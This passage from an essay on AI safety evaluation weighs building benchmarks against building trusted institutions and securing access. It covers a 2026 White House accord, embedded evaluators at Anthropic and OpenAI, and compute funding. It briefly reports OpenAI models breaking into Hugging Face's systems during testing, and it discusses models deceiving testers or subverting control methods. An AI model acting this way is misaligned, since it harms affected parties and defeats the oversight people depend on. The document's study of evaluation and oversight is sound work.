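On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an AI safety accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The task force responsible for it had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, the task force's chairs and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

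Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, about three months after signing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January.

An AI company can acquire an auditor quickly if its leaders and the president both want it to, so the critics can't argue that every institution takes years to build. But the deadline gives companies just four weeks to choose an auditor, and they may have to choose before anyone has settled the audit standards. Auditors who depend on a company for fees also have a reason to avoid upsetting it.

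The accord is nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps a quarrel with the White House. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies in this way instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more sceptically summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

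It is too early to tell which view is closer to the truth. The audits could become valuable if auditors find real problems and companies fix them, because outsiders would then have a reason to trust the next audit. But nobody can set a deadline for building that trust.

### Why identical reports can differ in value

Trusting a tester here means relying on its findings without repeating the work. One reason to do so is that other people have checked its earlier findings and they held up. Another is that the tester is independent, meaning it doesn't gain from one result over another. It also helps if a false report would probably be discovered and harm the tester.

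The Frontier AI Taskforce was making the case for independence when it warned against AI companies "marking their own homework". Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is seriously deceptive, and a report announces that it passed a deception test. An honest model passes 95% of the time, whoever runs the test. A deceptive model gets a pass from an independent tester 10% of the time. It gets one from its own developer 60% of the time, because the developer can rerun a failed test with different settings and publish the best result. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive is:

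- with an independent tester, (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 4%
- with the developer, (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 21%

The two reports could be identical word for word and still differ in who made them, when and how, and so in what reason others have to rely on them. An AI system could regenerate the text of the independent report in seconds, but the regenerated text would give readers no reason to put the risk at 4%.

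The risk of losing future work can deter testers from hiding bad results. Suppose a tester could earn $1 million by hiding a bad result to please a client, but would lose $10 million of future work if anyone found out. Hiding the result is profitable on average only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. A tester that opened last month has less to lose, so the risk of discovery deters it less.

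Testers build a track record slowly, partly because the number of models they can judge is limited. If outsiders checked 30 of a tester's verdicts and found no mistakes, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. AI might speed up the process. An automated auditor could judge a thousand old cases with known outcomes, or look for flaws that researchers deliberately planted in models. This would give it some record within days, though it might have seen the old cases in training, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

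People also need less trust when they can check the work themselves. For example, the Lean community could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. The critics' case for trust is therefore strongest for fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether good scores on a deception benchmark mean a model is safe to release.

### When papers become too cheap to check

Cheap AI labour is already making it harder to decide what to read. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), which announced the cap, called it a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". If moderators' total hours stayed the same, each paper would get about half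 as much of their time.

Submissions kept rising despite the cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,152 submissions in October, a record at the time. Submissions might have risen faster without the cap, so the increase doesn't show that the cap failed.

The cap does show how hard it is to replace a trusted filter. An AI could easily read 42,000 papers a month, but authors and readers would have to accept its verdicts, and the TASTE study found that most models couldn't predict which research proposals experts preferred. A limit on the number of papers is easier to apply, but it treats careful and careless authors alike. This is decent evidence for the critics' view that checking becomes scarce as papers get easier to produce. But the evidence comes from all of science, and AI safety may be small enough for people to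 keep up with the best work by other means.

One way to choose among papers is to look at who wrote them. A deception benchmark from the UK institute would probably attract more users than a slightly better one from three unknown researchers. Judging papers this way saves readers time, but it also makes it harder for newcomers to correct an established institution's mistakes.

### Two resignations

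People can lose trust much faster than they build it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

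By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Readers learned something from Robinson's departure about the conditions in which people wrote the reports, and might sensibly check them more closely. But the reports themselves didn't change, and calling a culture broken doesn't identify an error in them. Nobody seems to have measured how far trust in either company fell. A former employee may have a grievance, though giving up a job at a leading AI company suggests that the concern is sincere. Both companies have since agreed to let outside assessors work with them more closely.

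A simple calculation shows how one event can undo a good reputation. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a company is candid, meaning that it hides only 1% of its bad test results. The alternative is an evasive company that hides 30%. If one hidden result comes to light, the odds that the company is candid fall from 9 to 1 to:

9 × (0.01 / 0.3) = 0.3

That is a probability of about 23%. Each bad result the company then discloses multiplies the odds by 0.99 / 0.7, or about 1.4, so it would have to disclose about ten to bring the probability back to 90%. AI can't do much to speed up this recovery, because the company first needs ten bad results to disclose.

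### Putting institutions to the same test

Institutions do well on some of the measures that critics apply to benchmarks and badly on others. Few people could rebuild a respected testing organisation at short notice, and the delay while they tried could be very harmful. In the earlier formula for an artifact's value, this means q is low and D is high, which favours building the institution now.

Upkeep is a much bigger problem for an institution than for a dataset. Storing a benchmark costs almost nothing, whereas five years of the UK institute at its present budget would cost £330 million. The institute does new work every year for that money, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it will be useful at crunch time only if the funding continues and whoever runs it stays interested. If an institution has an 80% chance each year of staying with a subject, it has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵)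 of staying with it for five years.

Private institutions are fragile too. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable foundation could no longer pay grants it had promised to hundreds of people. Cotra made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks to help. In 2023, Cotra took over Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants after everyone who had worked on them had left.

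Companies can also gain influence over the institutions that test them. On the day the UK renamed its institute, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to pursue the economic opportunities of AI. In October 2026 the Treasury said that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A government that wants companies' gifts, and whose testers rely on their goodwill, has reasons to avoid an argument with them, though none of this shows that the institute has been lenient with any company.

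Institutions may keep a bad framing in use longer than a dataset would. Suppose the accord's auditors adopt a definition of deception that covers only false statements. As in the earlier example with coding agents, developers could then look much more successful at reducing deception than they were. A critic could publish a better benchmark the next day, but changing the audit standard would mean persuading officials, auditors and six companies, some of which had already trained their models to pass.

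Unlike a dataset, an institution can correct itself, because its staff can notice a new problem and start working on it. Supporters could call Kyle's creation of the criminal misuse team a useful correction, while critics could see it as the government imposing its own priorities on the institute. How well an institution corrects itself probably depends on whether its staff can change what they measure without a minister's permission.

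### How artifacts earn trust

Producing artifacts is partly a way to build institutions, because testers earn their reputations largely by producing good tests. DSIT describes Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running evaluations, as an international reference point. Petri now runs on Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety nonprofits around the world use the UK institute's tools, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Much of METR's reputation likewise comes from its measurements of time horizons.

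Institutions also make artifacts more useful. Whoever audits the six companies in 2027 will need tests and may not have time to design them. A deception benchmark that is ready by then could shape those audits, for better or worse, but one that arrives a year later might have to replace a test the auditors already use.

For the same reasons, an institution that neglects its artifacts will probably lose the trust that makes it valuable. Suppose the UK institute kept its staff and its good relations with companies but used a faulty benchmark to clear a deceptive model. Its reputation would make the mistake worse, because more people would have relied on the result.

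The team could build some trust without founding an institution. Before each major model release, it could publish a prediction of how often the model will deceive people in real use, and later report how accurate it was. It could also pay outsiders to look for faults in the benchmark and publish whatever they find. This might take a few weeks a year, and the early predictions would probably be poor. But after ten releases, developers would have some basis for deciding how far to rely on the benchmark's scores. A later AI system might make better predictions, but it couldn't make them before the release of models that were already out.

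## Access to models, computing power and company information

The team could predict a model's behaviour much better if it could test the model before release, but only the developer can allow that. Remaking old work also depends on access. An AI system may be able to rebuild a benchmark in a day, but somebody needs permission to use the system, money to run it and, for some benchmarks, facts about the model they want to test. Critics who expect cheap regeneration therefore have to say who will be able to do it.

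People use the word "access" for several different things, which would help the team in different ways:

| Kind of access | What the team could do with it |
|---|---|
| Released models | Generate scenarios, and compare models that anyone can use |
| Unreleased models | Test a model before its developer releases it or relies on it internally |
| Computing power | Run thousands of long tests, or train models of its own |
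| Internal company information | Learn how a developer trained a model, and whether it has misled the developer's own staff |
| A say in decisions | Delay a release, or have the developer change the training, after a bad result |

Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. An outside tester might know exactly how a company trained a model and still have no influence over its release.

### Days instead of weeks

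For several years, outside testers mostly got a short look at a model just before its release. OpenAI has supported this kind of testing since the launch of GPT-4. In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some testers now got days with a new model instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Tests were also getting larger and more expensive to run.

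Rare behaviour is easier to miss when a team has less time for testing. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1 of every 200 long tasks, and the team can run 50 tasks a day. In 30 days it can run 1,500 tasks, and the chance of seeing no deception is about 0.05%. In five days it can run only 250, and that chance rises to 29%. A ready-made benchmark helps because the team can spend all five days running tests.

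Testing just before release can also be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught this. It adds that many risks depend on both the model and the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Outsiders can't learn about these procedures by sending questions to a model.

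### Two arrangements for outside assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise that month. The two companies have carried out their promises quite differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's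 own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a narrower assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the company's team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

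| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Broad use of internal tools, and open conversations with staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and conversations with pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, and many past transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
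| Other limits on publication | The company has no veto | Nothing based on staff conversations, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can the assessor discuss the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. If Transluce wants more access during the six weeks, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce can publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

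*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

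NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thought interviews were important because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that the field had no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them.

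Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI has chosen capable assessors and given them valuable work, but hasn't yet done what Altman promised. As written, Anthropic's terms are clearly better for an assessor who doesn't know in advance where the problem is.

### What six people with laptops can tell everyone else

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only the public report would have found it much harder to reach that second conclusion.

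The companion study was harder for readers to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a much broader scope than the categories announced in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say how much they relied on redacted material. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

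The redactions matter more because the evidence is ambiguous. Another researcher might have read it differently, but outsiders can't see it to judge for themselves. Redactions don't have to be this extensive, though. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

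Inside access lets METR's staff learn things that a benchmark would never reveal, but it doesn't replace public artifacts, because anyone can rerun a public benchmark and argue about the result.

### Models for approved customers

Access to released models is also becoming less equal. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* presented two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

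This probably wouldn't hinder the deception team much, since it could write and run ordinary workplace scenarios with Fable. It would be a bigger problem for a small group testing whether a model hides its actions while attacking a computer network, because the safeguards might block the test. The group would have to convince Anthropic that it was a suitable customer before it could regenerate a benchmark on that subject.

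There are good reasons for such restrictions. Companies also keep their most capable models to themselves, at least for a time, which is a different practice. Transluce's agreement covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

### Buying AI labour at crunch time

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ajeya Cotra said that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to pay people. She thought AI might do the work better than most of those people within a few years. If so, most of the money should go to using AI models or renting chips. The foundation already paid for many grantees' AI subscriptions. Cotra suggested tracking spending on AI separately and checking whether its share was rising as fast as AI was improving.

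A foundation that waits for cheap AI labour may find that the leading company won't sell its best model, or will charge far more than it does now because the same chips could be training an even better model. The foundation could protect itself against high prices by buying chips and renting them out until it needed them, or by buying shares in companies like Nvidia that should gain if computing power becomes scarce.

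If the price of computing power rose fivefold, a foundation with no investments that rose with it could buy only 20% as much as before. If a fifth of its money had been in assets that also rose fivefold, its funds would have grown by 80% and it could buy 36% as much, which is still a large cut. Buying computing power also doesn't provide access to the newest models, so the foundation would have to negotiate for that separately.

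Cotra expected the best models to remain for sale at the start of crunch time, because the leading companies would probably be within about a month of each other, and a company that held back its best model would lose customers to its rivals. The gaps could widen later. If a company's capabilities double in one year, quadruple in the next and grow eightfold in the third, and a rival follows the same path a year behind, the leader is twice as capable after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. With steady doubling, it would stay only twice as capable. A company with an eightfold lead could sell a model much weaker than its best without losing customers to its rival.

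Funders could also spend too soon. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, imagined a foundation spending $10 billion at the first signs of rapid progress and having nothing left when it mattered. Cotra agreed that this fear could make people hesitate. This is a difficulty for the regeneration objection because outside groups may be able to buy plenty of AI labour only for a short period, and they may not recognise that period when it comes.

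### Whether companies will use their AI labour for safety

AI companies won't have to buy AI labour from anyone else, but they might use very little of it for safety. Cotra thought this was the most likely way for their plans to fail. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign only 100 of them to safety, because its competitors would be close behind.

Another writer based the argument on what companies do now. They already employ many people who could work on alignment, most of whom work on making AI more capable. If competition justifies that today, it will probably justify it again when the leader is only a few months ahead. A company might answer that present systems are far from dangerous, and that it would change its priorities once that changed. The writer replied that a company that intends to put safety first later could show it by doing so now.

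One commenter questioned whether companies would need to change their priorities at all. Suppose a company has 950 people working on capabilities and 50 on safety, then adds 100,000 AI workers:

| | Capabilities workers | Safety workers |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 950 | 50 |
| AI workers split in the same proportions | 95,950 | 5,050 |
| Only 100 AI workers assigned to safety | 100,850 | 150 |

If the proportions stay the same, both groups become 101 times larger, and safety research might keep pace. But if only 100 AI workers are assigned to safety, the safety group triples while the capabilities group grows more than a hundredfold. The commenter also suggested that a shortage of computing power might hold back capabilities research more than alignment research.

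The reply about computing power doesn't hold for every kind of safety work. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, notes that some methods need large-scale training. A safety team using these methods would need some of the company's chips just when everyone else wanted them, and would probably have to persuade the company well in advance to provide them.

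Wiblin suggested that companies could agree to spend half their computing power on safety, or that governments could require it. Cotra expected competition law to obstruct an agreement between companies. A legal requirement would need a definition of safety research, and inspectors with enough technical knowledge to tell whether a project met it. Cotra preferred companies to raise the share steadily as their models improve, since large organisations are bad at sudden changes, and to report what share of their human and AI labour goes to safety.

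Even a company that provides little AI labour might have enough to rebuild a benchmark. If the job takes 2,000 hours of AI work, 100 AI workers could finish it in 20 hours, though someone would still have to decide to put it ahead of their other work. A lack of labour would matter much more for a research programme that needs millions of hours.

### The same benchmark inside and outside a company

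If rebuilding the benchmark takes 2,000 hours, as before, and running an agent costs $4 an hour, as Chen and colleagues estimated, the rebuild costs $8,000. For a company with 100,000 AI workers, those 2,000 hours are a little over a minute of its total AI labour. An outside group with $50,000 a year for AI could also afford the rebuild today. But if demand at crunch time raised the price 25-fold, it would cost $200,000, and the group would have to rely on the benchmark that already existed.

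If the company has a 95% chance of regenerating an artifact in time and the group has a 20% chance, the group is sixteen times as likely to need the original (80% versus 5%). The objection can therefore hold for the company but not for the group. People who make artifacts now should perhaps worry less about what a leading AI company will want in 2029 and more about what a university, a small nonprofit or a regulator will lack.

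Axios describes a case of this difference. Somebody asked the testing company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, requiring models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One leading AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

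The contrast is weaker for simple artifacts. An outside group doesn't need the newest model to write 300 conversations that tempt a chatbot to deceive, because Bloom could do that with 2025 models. The group could also download an open model, which no company can take back, though it might be less capable than the best private ones.

A group that has the old benchmark may still be unable to use it. Running 300 short conversations is cheap, but running 300 week-long programming projects could cost more than building the test did. The company may also have trained its models on a public benchmark, or the models may have become too good for the test to be useful. Outsiders would get more from a benchmark with some hidden questions, instructions for making harder ones, and a cheaper version that gives a rough answer. Adding these would take the benchmark's developers extra time now, and an AI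 company would probably need them least.

### How long access lasts

Some critics would rather spend the year obtaining access, but their argument depends on that access lasting longer than a benchmark would. Companies grant most of it voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers who work with the companies have to "stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing times and limited access.

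*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from this work.

Those are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can dismiss METR. However, Gyges wrote before METR published its two studies in November. One wouldn't expect a captive evaluator to say publicly that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold, even if METR has no power to act on it.

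Access also loses much of its value when a team has no methods to apply. If the deception team got six weeks inside a company and spent four of them building tests, it would have two weeks left to run them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Transluce negotiated the right to bring some of its own tools and tests to OpenAI. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming, and that work may have helped it get the new assignment.

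Computing power raises the same problem. In the post, the Apollo Research member asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of computing power into a predictable increase in safety, and suggests preparing procedures that a new model can be plugged into as soon as it arrives, such as tests of whether the model is fit to monitor other models. The writer accepts the regeneration objection almost completely, expecting AI systems as good as top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The writer still thinks the work is worth doing, because a lead of a few months or years would let people use each system to make the next one safer.

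A legal right to information should last longer than access granted as a favour, because a company can't withdraw it when a finding is embarrassing. Wiblin had worked at Australia's Productivity Commission, a government body that could demand almost any document from any company in the country, though it rarely used that power. Cotra doubted that a similar arrangement would be enough for AI, because an agency with 10 or even 50 people might struggle to interpret the evidence quickly or to make others listen. Cotra would rather have companies publish more, so that sceptical experts could examine the same data and change their minds in public. Cotra described two state laws, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, as steps in this direction, since both focus on transparency and protect whistleblowers.

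Laws can change too, but a legislature has to vote to remove a right, whereas Altman's "employee-like" access had shrunk to limited pilots within about two months. A right to documents still doesn't include a right to chips or a say over releases. A team that can get only voluntary access should at least get the terms in writing. It could ask for permission to run a hidden part of its benchmark on every new internal model, and to say publicly when the company refuses. If the company later ended the agreement, the team would still have the benchmark.
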